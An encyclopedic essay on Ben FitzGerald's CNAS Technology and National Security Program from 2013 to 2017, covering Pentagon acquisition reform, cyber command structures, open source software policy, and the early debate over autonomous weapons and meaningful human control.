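# Ben FitzGerald and the CNAS Technology and National Security Program, 2013–2017

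## Who is Ben FitzGerald, and what program did he build at CNAS?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies defense and national security. In the autumn of 2013 it opened a Technology and National Security Program under Ben FitzGerald, an Australian consultant who had run war games for the Pentagon and other clients. He directed the program until March 2017, when he left for the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Most of his own work at CNAS concerned how the US military develops and buys technology. The program also took part in a debate that was just beginning in 2013, over weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves.

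### From the computer industry to war games

FitzGerald came to defense from information technology. Lowy Institute's *Ben FitzGerald*, a profile on the Australian think tank's site, lists early jobs at Unisys, Rational Software and IBM, where he helped government clients, including signals intelligence agencies, fit their technology to their goals. He then moved to the United States to set up the North American business of Noetic, a privately owned strategy consultancy. According to CNAS's *Ben FitzGerald*, this was the firm's first venture abroad, and it earned him export awards from the Australian Capital Territory in 2007, 2008 and 2011. Both profiles are institutional biographies, so their praise is weak evidence, but they name specific clients: the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Marine Corps, Joint Forces Command and the United Nations.

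Much of the work was war-gaming. Players in a war game receive a scenario and make the decisions commanders or officials would face, and the organizers watch which plans and assumptions fail. FitzGerald designed and led such games for audiences from staff officers to four-star generals, on subjects as different as peacekeeping doctrine and combat in coastal cities.

His first CNAS paper drew directly on a Noetic project named NeXTech. *Everywhere man* (Roth, 2018) recounts that the Pentagon hired Noetic to assess what emerging technologies would mean for future warfare, in a project led by the Rapid Reaction Technology Office. The project aimed to find technologies that, like the computer in 1980, were real but not yet recognized as transforming the world. The team interviewed scientists, investors and military leaders, then ran a series of games with partners including the Army War College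 and the Naval Academy. Players tried each technology in several settings, from high-intensity war to earthquake relief, and considered how a drug cartel or a terrorist group might use it against the United States.

Daily Nexus' *Questioning the Future of Technological Warfare* (2013), a Noetic intern's account in a student newspaper, describes the fourth game, on legal, ethical and political questions. The philosopher Patrick Lin played in what was evidently the same game. Lin (2013), in *Pain Rays and Robot Swarms*, describes its main scenario, set in 2025, in which a rogue state seems ready to use biological weapons and the United States could send a swarm of robotic insects to spy on the stockpile and eat away at production materials. For the lawyers, much depended on whether this was a military action, which the United States would have to acknowledge, or an intelligence mission. The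 ethicists asked who would be responsible if a robot malfunctioned and attacked a child. Lin considered the manufacturer, the commanding officer and the president but found no satisfactory answer. FitzGerald's firm was therefore already hosting debates about accountability for autonomous machines half a year before he joined CNAS.

Sources disagree about when NeXTech took place and who led it. Roth dates the project to 2009, but she wrote nearly a decade later, and sources from the time suggest a later date. In *What Churchill Can Teach Us About the Coming Era of Lasers, Cyborgs* (October 2013), one of the organizers described it as work of "the last year", and the intern saw the fourth game in early 2013. The Lowy profile says FitzGerald "led NeXTech", while Lin names Peter W. Singer, author of the robotics book *Wired for War*, as director of the game he attended. FitzGerald probably ran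 the project as head of Noetic's American business while Singer directed the games, though neither source states this explicitly.

### The program and its remit

FitzGerald joined CNAS on 1 September 2013, and the center announced the program on 9 October. The announcement, *Center for New American Security Establishes New Program on Technology* (2013), describes a program to explore "the nexus of strategy, technology and business" and produce practical ideas for officials and companies. The program took over the center's existing work on cybersecurity and internet freedom and added manufacturing, innovation and the effect of technology on the people who make and carry out strategy, but the announcement does not list autonomous weapons.

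The first two adjunct fellows, Bob Butler and Peter Levin, had backgrounds in networks and data. Butler had been the Pentagon's first deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy and was by then an executive at a data center company. Levin, who held patents in chip design, had been chief technology officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs and had founded a data firm.

In an interview that CNAS (2013) republished that October, FitzGerald said that he and his colleagues did not necessarily want to tell the Pentagon how to make its "18th attempt at acquisition reform". (Acquisition is the department's word for developing and buying equipment and services.) He attributed the expensive failures of recent years to a clash between old ways of doing business and new kinds of technology, not to inept leaders. Despite his initial reluctance, he went on to write about acquisition more than any other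 subject.

### "Game Changers"

The program's first paper, *Game Changers*, came out on 27 September 2013, less than four weeks after FitzGerald's arrival and before the program was publicly announced. He wrote it with Shawn Brimley, a CNAS vice president, and Kelley Sayler, a research associate. They warned against assuming that American advantages in military technology would continue without "sustained attention to both policy and investment choices" (FitzGerald, Sayler and Brimley, 2013).

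The three authors explained their reasoning two weeks later in CNAS's *The End of the U.S. Military's Tech Edge?* (2013). During the Cold War, the United States faced much larger Soviet forces and chose to buy fewer but better weapons, which eventually gave it stealth aircraft and precision munitions. Later generations of planners took the resulting lead for granted. The authors thought it was fragile because rivals could now acquire advanced technology more easily, commercial firms were producing more innovation than the defense industry, and research budgets were likely to fall.

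Callan, a columnist for *Aviation Week*, lists the five technologies that the paper examined:

- additive manufacturing, or 3D printing
- autonomous vehicles
- directed energy, such as high-energy lasers
- cyber capabilities
- human performance modification

The list matches NeXTech's five fields (materials, hardware, energy, software and biotechnology) almost exactly, so the selection owed more to the Pentagon project than to any new survey by CNAS. The authors added an account of the consequences. A laser that can fire repeatedly at incoming missiles might cancel the advantage of an attacker who has more of them. Once both sides have precise and stealthy weapons, swarms of cheap autonomous systems could instead make numbers a factor in war again.

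They argue that no technology changes the game through its technical merits alone. A technology also needs a relevant military problem and a concept for its use, and it has to suit the values of the society and the culture of the organization that would adopt it. Their example of a failure is the Active Denial System, a microwave-like beam that causes unbearable pain but, in principle, no lasting injury. The military sent it to Afghanistan and recalled it unused after critics attacked it as a "pain ray". Lin drew on the same case and put the development cost at over $100 million.

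The paper recommended that Congress pass a law requiring the Department of Defense to report every year on research and development across the whole department. It also recommended that the department create a standing task force on next-generation technology and run war games over several years, similar to a permanent version of NeXTech, to explore how new technology might shift the balance between rival militaries.

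Scott Cheney-Peters and Krajewski, who wrote separate halves of a review for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), a forum for naval writers, found the paper useful but flawed. Cheney-Peters, a US Navy reserve officer, called the framework "somewhat muddled", with unexplained terms such as "congruence" and "perspectives". A companion article by the same authors indirectly supports his criticism. It drops both terms and states the conditions in ordinary words, which makes it easier to follow.

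Przemyslaw Krajewski, a Polish naval blogger, questioned why the paper puts so much stress on technology if a technology matters only together with a problem and a concept. In one of the paper's own examples, the German Blitzkrieg of 1940, he argued that the novelty lay in the concept, since Germany combined tanks, aircraft and radios that its opponents also had.

This criticism is unfair to the theory, since the authors say much the same thing themselves, but it is a stronger criticism of their advice. The proposed annual research report and technology task force both concern the supply of technology, and only the war games would produce concepts for using it. The framework also gives little help with choosing what to fund. The authors concede that it is "immensely difficult to predict" which technologies will matter, and their conditions are better for explaining a failure like the pain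 ray afterwards than for predicting one.

The article's one firm position on autonomy is that humans should remain "the ultimate arbiters of using force". The authors had in mind a president deciding whether to use force first in a crisis. They did not say how much a missile or drone should be allowed to do after launch, the question diplomats and campaigners had begun to argue about.

### The autonomous weapons debate in 2012–2014

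The Pentagon had issued its own rules ten months before "Game Changers". Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only targets that a human operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the Pentagon kept when it updated the directive in 2023.

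Three classes of weapon could go through the ordinary approval process. Semi-autonomous weapons could use lethal force, as long as those on unmanned platforms did not choose new targets after losing contact with their operators. Autonomous weapons under human supervision could defend manned bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but could not select humans as targets. Autonomous weapons without supervision could use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

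Anything else needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development began and again before the weapon entered service. They had to be satisfied with its testing, safeguards against failure, and legality. In cases of "urgent military operational need," they could ask the deputy secretary to waive all these requirements except the legal review.

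Critics of autonomous weapons disagreed about the directive's effect. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called it the first such policy by any country and "in effect a moratorium", though one with loopholes. The physicist Mark Gubrud, in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), instead saw a presumption that the United States would build and use these weapons, and quoted a line instructing commanders to "use" them in accordance with the directive. That line is weak evidence, because in full it sets conditions on use and does not order any. But Gubrud was right that the directive contains no ban. It leaves decisions about lethal autonomous weapons to senior officials, and whether it acts as a moratorium depends on what they decide.

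Seven non-governmental organizations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012 and launched it publicly in London on 23 April 2013. In its opening statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the campaign demanded a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of such weapons before anyone deployed them. The campaigners argued that a machine lacks the judgment to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh whether an attack is proportionate, and that nobody would clearly be responsible when it killed wrongly. They also feared an arms race, and thought that governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Several member groups had helped win the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, so the demand was more realistic than the campaign's name might suggest.

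Countries first debated lethal autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed by consensus to hold a meeting of experts. It took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, and UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) describes it as "the very first step" by states and organizations to examine these weapons. In a press release that October, CNAS (2014) misdated the CCW discussions to May 2013, perhaps confusing them with the Human Rights Council debate.

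The fullest account of the meeting is *Report on Activities* by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator (Wareham, 2014). She counts 86 governments in attendance, five of which called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. No country vigorously defended the weapons, although the Czech Republic and Israel spoke of their desirability. She identifies "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 had introduced the year before, as the main point of common ground. Wareham had an interest in finding such agreement, and by her own account it was limited, since the US delegation kept to the directive's "appropriate" levels of human judgment. The Arms Control Association reported that two speakers also disagreed about the law. Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor, said many states thought existing law already gave a robust framework, while the UN investigator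 Christof Heyns said new legal concepts would be necessary.

### FitzGerald's program and Scharre's initiative

Paul Scharre, not FitzGerald, was the CNAS speaker in Geneva. Scharre told the delegates that states needed "rules for the road" and warned them against treating machines as decision-makers. He had joined CNAS in January 2014 after five years in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where, according to CNAS (2014), he played a leading role in setting policy on unmanned and autonomous systems. CNAS hired him to direct the 20YY Warfare Initiative, a separate multiyear effort on how emerging technologies would shape war.

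That initiative's founding paper was *20YY* (Work and Brimley, 2014), a study of war in the robotic age by the center's chief executive and its director of studies. They name Scharre as the initiative's leader and thank FitzGerald only as one of several colleagues who commented on drafts. Most of the center's work on military robots came from Scharre's initiative, including the report on robot swarms released on 15 October (CNAS, 2014).

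Two weeks later CNAS announced Ethical Autonomy, a project on autonomous weapons co-directed by FitzGerald, Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe it as a joint effort of FitzGerald's program and the 20YY initiative, with money from the MacArthur Foundation.

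## What did FitzGerald think was wrong with how the Pentagon gets its technology?

FitzGerald's reports on acquisition returned to a complaint he had made in October 2013 about old ways of doing business and new kinds of technology. He thought the old ways dated from the Cold War, when the Pentagon paid for the important research and could keep the results to itself. He came to believe that many people in the department could see the problem but had little reason to act on it.

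### Cheaper aircraft, built faster

Less than three months after "Game Changers", Martin and FitzGerald (2013) made a first concrete proposal in *Process Over Platforms*. They argued that digital design, robotic assembly and 3D printing could "change the game" in buying combat aircraft by giving the Pentagon unmanned aircraft that cost less, took less time to develop and build, and still met its operational requirements. A military that can produce a new drone quickly has less need to guess what it will want in thirty years.

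Aaron Martin was a director of strategic planning at Northrop Grumman, which sold unmanned aircraft to the military. He probably knew more about production than most think-tank writers, but he also had an interest in the paper's conclusion. Shorter cycles and lower prices would also threaten the long programs that large contractors profit from, so the paper is more than advertising. Still, an estimate of the savings would be more convincing from someone outside the industry.

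### Rules from the Cold War

*Creative Disruption* (FitzGerald and Sayler, 2014) extended the complaint from aircraft to the whole defense industry. FitzGerald and Sayler wrote it for a task force led by William Lynn, a former deputy secretary of defense, and James Stavridis, a retired admiral. After months of working groups, interviews and surveys, they described a "growing disconnect" between what the Pentagon needed and what its acquisition rules and the business climate could provide.

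FitzGerald explained the history behind this most clearly in a speech two years later, which CNAS (2016) transcribed. During the Cold War the United States faced one large opponent and had one grand strategy, containment. The government paid for research on microprocessors, satellite navigation and computer networks, and Americans had privileged access to it. Industry turned the results into precision weapons and surveillance systems, the military worked out new ways of fighting with them, and export controls kept them from the Soviet Union.

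FitzGerald argued that none of those conditions still held. Technology had spread to rivals, as he had warned in 2013. The country faced China, Russia, North Korea, terrorists and cyber attackers all at once, and the Pentagon's research money bought less influence as everyone else spent more. He also cited William Perry, a leading figure in the Cold War effort, who said the acquisition system was no better in 1973 than in 2016. If Perry was right, bad procedures cannot explain why the American lead was shrinking, since the country had gained that lead with procedures just as bad.

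"Creative Disruption" recommended that the Pentagon adopt a new acquisition strategy, change its rules on purchasing, intellectual property and regulation, collaborate more effectively with other countries, and tell companies clearly and predictably what it would buy. These recommendations are sensible but general, and they give an official little to act on. The paper also advised companies to invest for the long term, look for business in neighboring markets and, if no meaningful reform came, "design technology solutions around outdated policies" (CNAS 2014). FitzGerald and Sayler evidently thought a lack of reform was likely enough to plan for.

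### Who should command cyber operations?

Six weeks earlier, FitzGerald and Parker Wright, an Air Force lieutenant colonel on a fellowship at CNAS, had published *Digital Theaters* (2014), which addressed a narrower problem. Cyber was one of the few parts of the defense budget still growing, so they worried less about money than about who would give the orders.

US Cyber Command, which runs military operations on computer networks, put defense of the nation first. Inside Defense explained that the command had therefore given teams that protect critical infrastructure priority over the "combat mission teams" that support military operations abroad. Combatant commanders, each responsible for a region such as the Pacific or the Middle East, run those operations. Brookings' *The Digital Kasserine Pass* describes a dispute in which the regional commands wanted to combine cyber operations with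 their operations on land, at sea and in the air.

FitzGerald and Wright saw a danger either way. Under tight central control the new forces would mature slowly, while under loose control someone might misuse them, with consequences far beyond one region. They looked at how the military already commanded its space, global strike, special operations and electronic warfare forces. For each they weighed unity of effort against how quickly the forces respond, how many are available and how versatile the organization is. None of the four arrangements suited cyber well enough to copy. *CNAS On ‘Digital Theaters,’ And Decentralizing Cyber Command And Control* (2014) lists what they recommended in its place:

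- Cyber Command would keep ultimate authority over the combat mission teams but delegate operational control to the combatant commanders.
- Each combatant commander would set up a joint cyber component, a headquarters for all the cyber forces working in that command.
- Cyber Command would field specialized teams aligned with the individual services.
- Cyber Command would become a full unified command. Its chief would also go on running the National Security Agency, but only until the cyber force had established itself.

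The teams would stay at their home bases, since they can reach a network from anywhere.

In a 2015 guest article for the defense journalist Thomas Ricks, former Navy SEAL Chris Fussell objected to looking for a cyber command structure among existing ones. He recalled that special operations forces in Iraq had mapped al Qaeda as a hierarchy and tried to remove its leaders, when it was really a network that kept changing shape. He thought the search for a cyber model repeated that mistake. His objection is only half fair, because FitzGerald and Wright had themselves concluded that no existing model would do, and Fussell also wanted people close to the problem to act without waiting for headquarters. His better point is that changing who reports to whom does not make an organization share information quickly.

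The Pentagon later adopted the recommendation about rank, and Cyber Command became a unified command in May 2018, according to Caton's monograph for the Army War College. Delegation made much less progress. *Beyond the Build* says that Cyber Command's own service branches set up the headquarters supporting the combatant commanders. A later contributor to War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, complained that authority over offensive operations still rested almost exclusively with Cyber Command and its subordinate force. Another article in the magazine favors even more centralization, with one operational headquarters for the forces that support all the other commands.

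### The code underneath

The program returned to computing in August 2016 with *Open Source Software & the Department of Defense*. FitzGerald, Levin and Parziale (2016) pointed out that precision weapons, satellite navigation and command networks all depend on code, yet software hardly figured in the debate about America's shrinking lead. They wanted the Pentagon to use much more open source software, which anyone with access to the code may study, change and redistribute. They argued that more programmers would find and fix more flaws, and that the department would save on license fees and avoid depending on a single supplier.

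FitzGerald and his co-authors were responding to a White House policy of 8 August that required federal agencies to share new custom-written code with one another and to publish some of it. The policy exempted national security systems, such as weapons and military command networks, and the co-authors feared that the Pentagon would use this exemption as an excuse to keep buying closed software.

They expected most of the resistance to be about security, and they answered it with some useful distinctions. A department that modifies open source code need not publish its changes. Being able to read the code does not let someone alter the copy running on a military computer. A system can also contain open source parts without being open itself. But they go too far in writing that the security concerns "have been debunked", because open code gives more people the chance to find a mistake but doesn't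 ensure that anyone looks. One of their examples is OpenSSL, a free library that protects much of the traffic on the internet. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw in it, Heartbleed, which had been publicly visible for about two years.

Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote the foreword. By then he chaired Red Hat, a company that sells open source products. CNAS disclosed this and stated that Red Hat did not fund it. Congress later ordered the Pentagon to run a pilot program that included releasing at least 20 percent of new custom code as open source. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found in *DOD Needs to Fully Implement Program for Piloting Open Source Software* (2019) that the department had not fully implemented the pilot.

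### The verdict on Ash Carter

Ash Carter, who became defense secretary in February 2015, made innovation a central theme. He opened the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) in Silicon Valley to connect the Pentagon with technology companies. In April 2016, FitzGerald and DeJonge Schulman (2016) assessed his record in *12 Months In*, a 15-page paper written as a memo to Carter.

They credited Carter with reaching out beyond Washington. But innovation had "hit peak buzzword within the Pentagon", they wrote, and people suspected that the more the department talked about it, the less of it took place. FitzGerald told Defense News (2016) that because Carter often used "Silicon Valley" as shorthand for everything outside the Pentagon, generals flew to California for meetings that led nowhere, while traditional contractors felt that he no longer valued them. FitzGerald wanted Carter to focus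 on the Pentagon itself and change acquisition officials' incentives for taking risks. One way was to publicly cancel a project that was going badly and reward the people who had tried.

Within weeks Carter did something similar with DIUx, replacing its leadership, changing its structure and giving it more resources less than a year after its launch. FitzGerald praised him for it in Defense One's *The DIUx Is Dead. Long Live The DIUx* (2016). He argued that the defense bureaucracy rewards late failure. An official who admits a flaw early gains nothing, so a struggling program gets more money, time and layers of review until it collapses at a cost of billions. Carter, in his view, had shown that a leader could admit a failure early and learn from it. FitzGerald overlooked that the people who had run the first DIUx lost their positions, and other officials could easily have drawn the opposite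 lesson from that.

FitzGerald doubted that the new version would last, because it still had to "fight for relevance" and deliver products before its political support ran out. In his June speech he admitted he had at first been skeptical of Carter's method of making many small bets and hoping that some would outlast him, but he now expected at least a few to survive. He thought the next secretary would have to move from the edges of the Pentagon to its core, meaning the requirements system, testing, recruitment and other "unglamorous stuff".

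He urged the next secretary to do this work in the style of former defense secretary Robert Gates, and to fire people if necessary. A month earlier he had written that Gates's cancellations of large programs "did little to change the Pentagon's culture". FitzGerald seems to have admired Gates's decisiveness more than its results, and he never fully explained how repeating Gates's approach would work better.

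DIUx survived and dropped "Experimental" from its name. According to the Hoover Institution, two successive under secretaries chose not to support its growth. In April 2023 the unit began reporting directly to the secretary of defense again, according to the House Armed Services Committee, and Congress then wrote that arrangement into law. FitzGerald's doubts about the unit's place in the bureaucracy were therefore reasonable.

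### "Future Foundry" and the optionality strategy

In the same speech FitzGerald compared the F-22 fighter with Uber. The F-22 was a marvel of engineering, but the Air Force bought it by old methods, used it with old tactics and ended up with only 187. Uber invented little technology but changed how a business could work. He asked whether the F-22 had been worth its billions, given the other technologies and concepts the money might have bought.

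CNAS's *Future Foundry* (2016), which he wrote with Alexandra Sander and Jacqueline Parziale, turned this question into a general proposal. The authors called the Pentagon's difficulty "a matter of strategy", not simply of acquisition policy. Defense News (2016) remarked that this went against the usual emphasis in the Pentagon and Congress on a faster acquisition system. The authors even thought that the system worked "reasonably well for its intended purpose", which was to produce large weapons made only for the military. That is hard to reconcile with their complaint, a few paragraphs later, that decades of reform had brought few improvements in results.

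Under their optionality strategy, the Pentagon would stop betting on a few superior systems and hold a varied portfolio, with each investment offsetting a risk elsewhere in it. Officials would try several approaches and buy the most successful in quantity when needed. Commanders would develop different ways of fighting to match, and could combine stealthy unmanned strike aircraft with swarms of cheap drones to suit the operation. The United States might still lose its lead in some individual technology, but the strategy was meant to give it an advantage "in aggregate", across the whole portfolio.

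A single purchasing method could not supply such variety. A nuclear submarine and a small drone differ in their markets, capital needs and development times, yet the department pursued the same technology strategy for both. The authors divided the suppliers into four segments:

- military systems with little competition, such as aircraft carriers, submarines and nuclear weapons
- military systems with real competition, such as combat aircraft and armored vehicles
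- commercial technology adapted for military use
- purely commercial products, such as software and mobile devices

The authors thought the Pentagon could keep its traditional long-term planning for submarines and nuclear weapons. They wanted the greatest change in how it handled adapted commercial technology, for which it had no dedicated policy or process. *DOD needs new strategy to regain technological edge* (Carberry, 2016) describes their remedy as an additional acquisition pathway for building prototypes and turning commercial products into weapons and equipment in limited numbers.

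### Sixty stealth aircraft, or fifteen kinds

"Future Foundry" illustrates the logic with a 1994 passage by Air Force colonel John Warden. The United States had just over 60 F-117 stealth aircraft, and opponents had to prepare for them as if there were hundreds. But the F-117 flew within a narrow and well-known range of heights and speeds, so one good defense might defeat the whole fleet. Warden wanted an F-118 and an F-119 that flew quite differently, then more, until the country had ten to fifteen radically different systems with "probably just a squadron or two" of each. An enemy would have to discover how every system worked, which the paper calls the intelligence burden, and then invent a counter to each, which it calls the innovation burden.

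Warden's numbers add up to a much bigger force than the one he started with. At roughly 20 aircraft to a squadron, ten types would need 200 to 400 aircraft, and fifteen types would need 300 to 600. He also had space and information systems in mind, though. If the Air Force had divided its 60 aircraft evenly, each type would have had four to six, hardly enough to train crews and keep spare parts in stock.

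Variety also imposes costs on both sides. If each new type costs the United States *D* to develop and an opponent *C* to counter, then *n* types cost the two sides *nD* and *nC*. More variety therefore helps only if *C* is larger than *D*, or if the opponent can less easily afford the expense. An opponent could also avoid most of the cost by attacking what all the types share, such as runways, tankers and data links. The strategy therefore depends on making new designs cheap, which is the purpose of the 3D printing and digital engineering in "Process Over Platforms." The authors recognized that costs could instead heavily favor the opponent, and quoted a complaint that the United States was sending aircraft worth nearly $200 million each against the Islamic State's pickup trucks.

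### Could the Pentagon afford it?

FitzGerald and his co-authors wrote that the strategy "need not increase" the defense budget if the Pentagon carried it out well. They expected the Pentagon to draw on almost $2 trillion of global commercial research, manage running costs better and lose less money on failed programs. They put those losses at $58 billion to $116 billion between 1997 and 2015.

Those savings are smaller than they look. Over 19 years they average $3 billion to $6 billion a year, or roughly 5 to 9 percent of a $66 billion annual budget for research, development and testing. The lower figure comes from an official Pentagon report and the higher one from an unpublished analysis. Trying many things would also lead to cancellations, although earlier and cheaper ones, and having more types of equipment would tend to raise maintenance costs. Carberry quotes another passage in which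 the authors urge the Pentagon to prepare now "in anticipation of future budgetary flexibility", which suggests that they too expected more money to be needed eventually.

Their most striking statistic contains a mistake. They write that the Pentagon's research budget grew from $37 billion to $66 billion over four decades, "or roughly 175 percent", while global research spending grew more than ten times faster, by over 1,875 percent. The Pentagon's increase is about 78 percent. They probably divided 66 by 37, got 1.78 and forgot to subtract 1.

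Taken alone, the correction strengthens their case, because global spending would then have grown about 24 times as fast as the Pentagon's. But they give the Pentagon's figures in constant 2015 dollars and don't label the global figures that way. American prices rose more than fivefold between 1973 and 2015. If the global figure includes that inflation, real growth in global spending was closer to 250 or 270 percent, a little over three times the Pentagon's rate. The Pentagon's influence over research has certainly declined, but perhaps much less than the report claims.

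### Objections and replies

*Future Foundry*, by FitzGerald, Sander and Parziale, concedes several objections to its proposals. The department might be unable to manage or pay for so many projects, or to bring in new partners while supporting its old ones. New business models are hard to establish, and it might prove impossible to make all the data and software work together. The paper calls these "valid concerns" and replies that earlier strategies had required the country to mobilize its whole industry or invent the atomic bomb, GPS and the internet. This shows that the United States has done difficult things before, but not that the Pentagon of 2016 could run dozens of small programs at once, which takes administrative skill more than invention.

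They argue more convincingly that common software and open architectures, which let engineers replace one component without rebuilding the rest, would allow the varied force to work together.

The reviewer in The Diplomat's *Is This What the Pentagon’s ‘Third Offset’ Has Been Missing All Along?* liked the idea and compared it to the Air Force's "Century" series of fighters, developed in the 1950s. (The Third Offset was the Pentagon's plan to regain a military lead through new technology.) Several of the fighters failed, but the F-106 soon made up for the disappointing F-102, and the F-101, designed to intercept bombers, turned out to be a fine reconnaissance aircraft. The reviewer also pointed out that the Pentagon has a reason to prefer single systems, since having several types at the front makes supply confusing and expensive. Open architectures only partly solve this problem, because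 they may let two aircraft exchange data, but the aircraft will still need different engines, spare parts and mechanics.

Carberry asked how anyone would overcome the inertia that had defeated earlier reforms. The authors offered little beyond a determined secretary acting within the first 100 days, and they admitted that "no recent historical evidence" made such a change likely. If that failed, they wanted Congress to set the outcomes and let the department choose the methods, and they wanted companies to adapt on their own.

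### Acquisition reform in 2025 and 2026

Several of these ideas have since become Pentagon policy. The moderator of a Reagan Foundation panel summarized the problems described in the department's acquisition memo of 7 November 2025 as fragmented accountability, broken incentives and official behavior that discourages companies from investing. FitzGerald had blamed incentives in much the same way. According to *Low Cost Munitions, Higher Quantity Ships*, the Pentagon now plans to buy more than 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles over three years starting in 2027, and to look beyond its traditional contractors. The Air Force has also chosen two companies, General Atomics and Anduril, to build its first drone wingmen for fighter pilots, where it might once have chosen only one.

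The push for quantity has gone further than the push for variety, however. Ten thousand cheap missiles can exhaust an enemy's defenses, but they pose the puzzle Warden wanted only if their designs differ substantially. The reformers have also returned to rewriting the rules, which "Future Foundry" treated as secondary. Senator Roger Wicker argues that Congress must act because so much acquisition regulation rests on statute, and he has introduced the FORGED Act to change those laws. Blume comes closest to FitzGerald's old position in a January essay published by CNAS (2026), which calls the existing processes adequate and urges the department to concentrate on what it buys.

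The resemblances do not show that CNAS caused any of this. Axios connects the new interest in cheap, plentiful weapons with the drone war in Ukraine, which is a likelier cause than a 2016 think-tank report.

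## What did the program's projects say about autonomous weapons and drones?

FitzGerald co-directed the Ethical Autonomy project with Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, but he did not write its main papers, and its arguments about autonomous weapons are mainly theirs. They wrote two papers together in early 2015, and Scharre alone wrote a long report on accidents in 2016. Kelley Sayler, who had worked with FitzGerald on "Game Changers", helped Scharre and Horowitz with briefs for diplomats. FitzGerald contributed more to a parallel project on the spread of drones.

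### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, blamed much of the confusion in the debate on the word "autonomy", which people used for three independent things:

- how far a person controls the machine while it works
- how complex the machine is
- which task the machine performs by itself

Calling a whole machine "autonomous" means little unless you name the task it performs. A toaster and a landmine both run unsupervised on a simple mechanical switch, but they do very different jobs. For weapons, Scharre and Horowitz focused on the task of selecting and engaging specific targets. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen. With a human "on the loop", it picks targets itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", it picks targets itself and nobody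 can intervene.

They defined an autonomous weapon system as one meant, after activation, to find and attack targets that no person has specifically chosen. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target or a particular group of targets. Both definitions stay close to the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which Scharre had helped to shape. The main change is that they spell out the human's decision, which avoids suggesting that a machine "decides" things. The two men also proposed the plainer terms "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" weapons, but kept using the old ones.

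Their clearest example compares two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometers and travels at over 1,200 kilometers an hour, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. Whoever fires it must already have a particular radar in mind, or the missile will probably run out of fuel and fail. The Israeli Harpy can fly 500 kilometers at up to 185 kilometers an hour, which gives it about 2.7 hours to search for a radar and dive into it. The Harpy's sensor and software need not be more sophisticated than the missile's. It counts as autonomous because the person launching it does not choose a particular radar and knows only that it will attack one somewhere in a wide area.

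Few weapons met this definition in 2015. Scharre and Horowitz knew of no other loitering weapon like the Harpy in service, but they also counted the PMK-2 as autonomous. It is a Russian and Chinese sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes.

The definition's weakness is that the Harpy and the HARM differ only in how long and how wide an area they search, and Scharre and Horowitz never say how long a weapon may search before it becomes autonomous. Mark Gubrud, the physicist who had criticized the directive, published a reply to them in December 2014. Scharre and Horowitz cite it while answering critics who think that any missile with a seeker already "selects" its target. If so, they respond, autonomous weapons have existed for nearly 75 years and the discussion is "a lot of fuss for nothing". That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to ban every homing missile, but it doesn't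 settle whether a missile that flies toward several ships and picks one of them is autonomous.

Weapons with a human on the loop were much more common. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had or were developing defensive systems, such as the Patriot and the ship-based Phalanx gun, that can fire on incoming missiles and rockets without waiting for approval. In later papers they wrote that 30 countries "possess" or "employ" such systems. This slightly overstates the finding, because their list has exactly 30 countries and includes South Africa for a vehicle defense system that had not yet entered service.

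These systems defend bases and vehicles with people in them, target objects rather than people, and have operators close enough to switch them off by hand. In a 2013 report that Scharre and Horowitz reprint in part, Christof Heyns, the UN investigator, warned that a robot may act in nanoseconds, on information its supervisor cannot see, so that the human is out of the loop in practice.

### How much human control is enough?

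Campaigners for a ban wanted "meaningful human control" over every weapon, but had not agreed on what made control meaningful. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, discussed an example from the campaigners in which a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light goes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

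Horowitz and Scharre looked at how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews use weapons now and concluded that meaningful control has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

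The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, had asked for much more in May 2014. It wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", to take an active part in the attack with enough time to deliberate, and to have a way to suspend or abort it quickly.

Horowitz and Scharre replied that war had almost never met this standard. Commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since the catapult, and a slinger cannot call back a stone after throwing it. A fighter pilot may have seconds to fire at an aircraft he detects only through sensors and computers. They argued that governments would not adopt a rule forbidding weapons that armies have used for centuries, and that such a rule would not address what is new about autonomy.

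The argument is a stronger objection to the wording of ICRAC's standard than to its purpose. A stone lands within seconds and cannot choose a different victim on the way, but a Harpy may search for hours. In that time civilians can move or the fighting can stop, so the power to abort would matter a great deal. ICRAC could have answered most of the objection by limiting its standard to weapons that choose their own targets.

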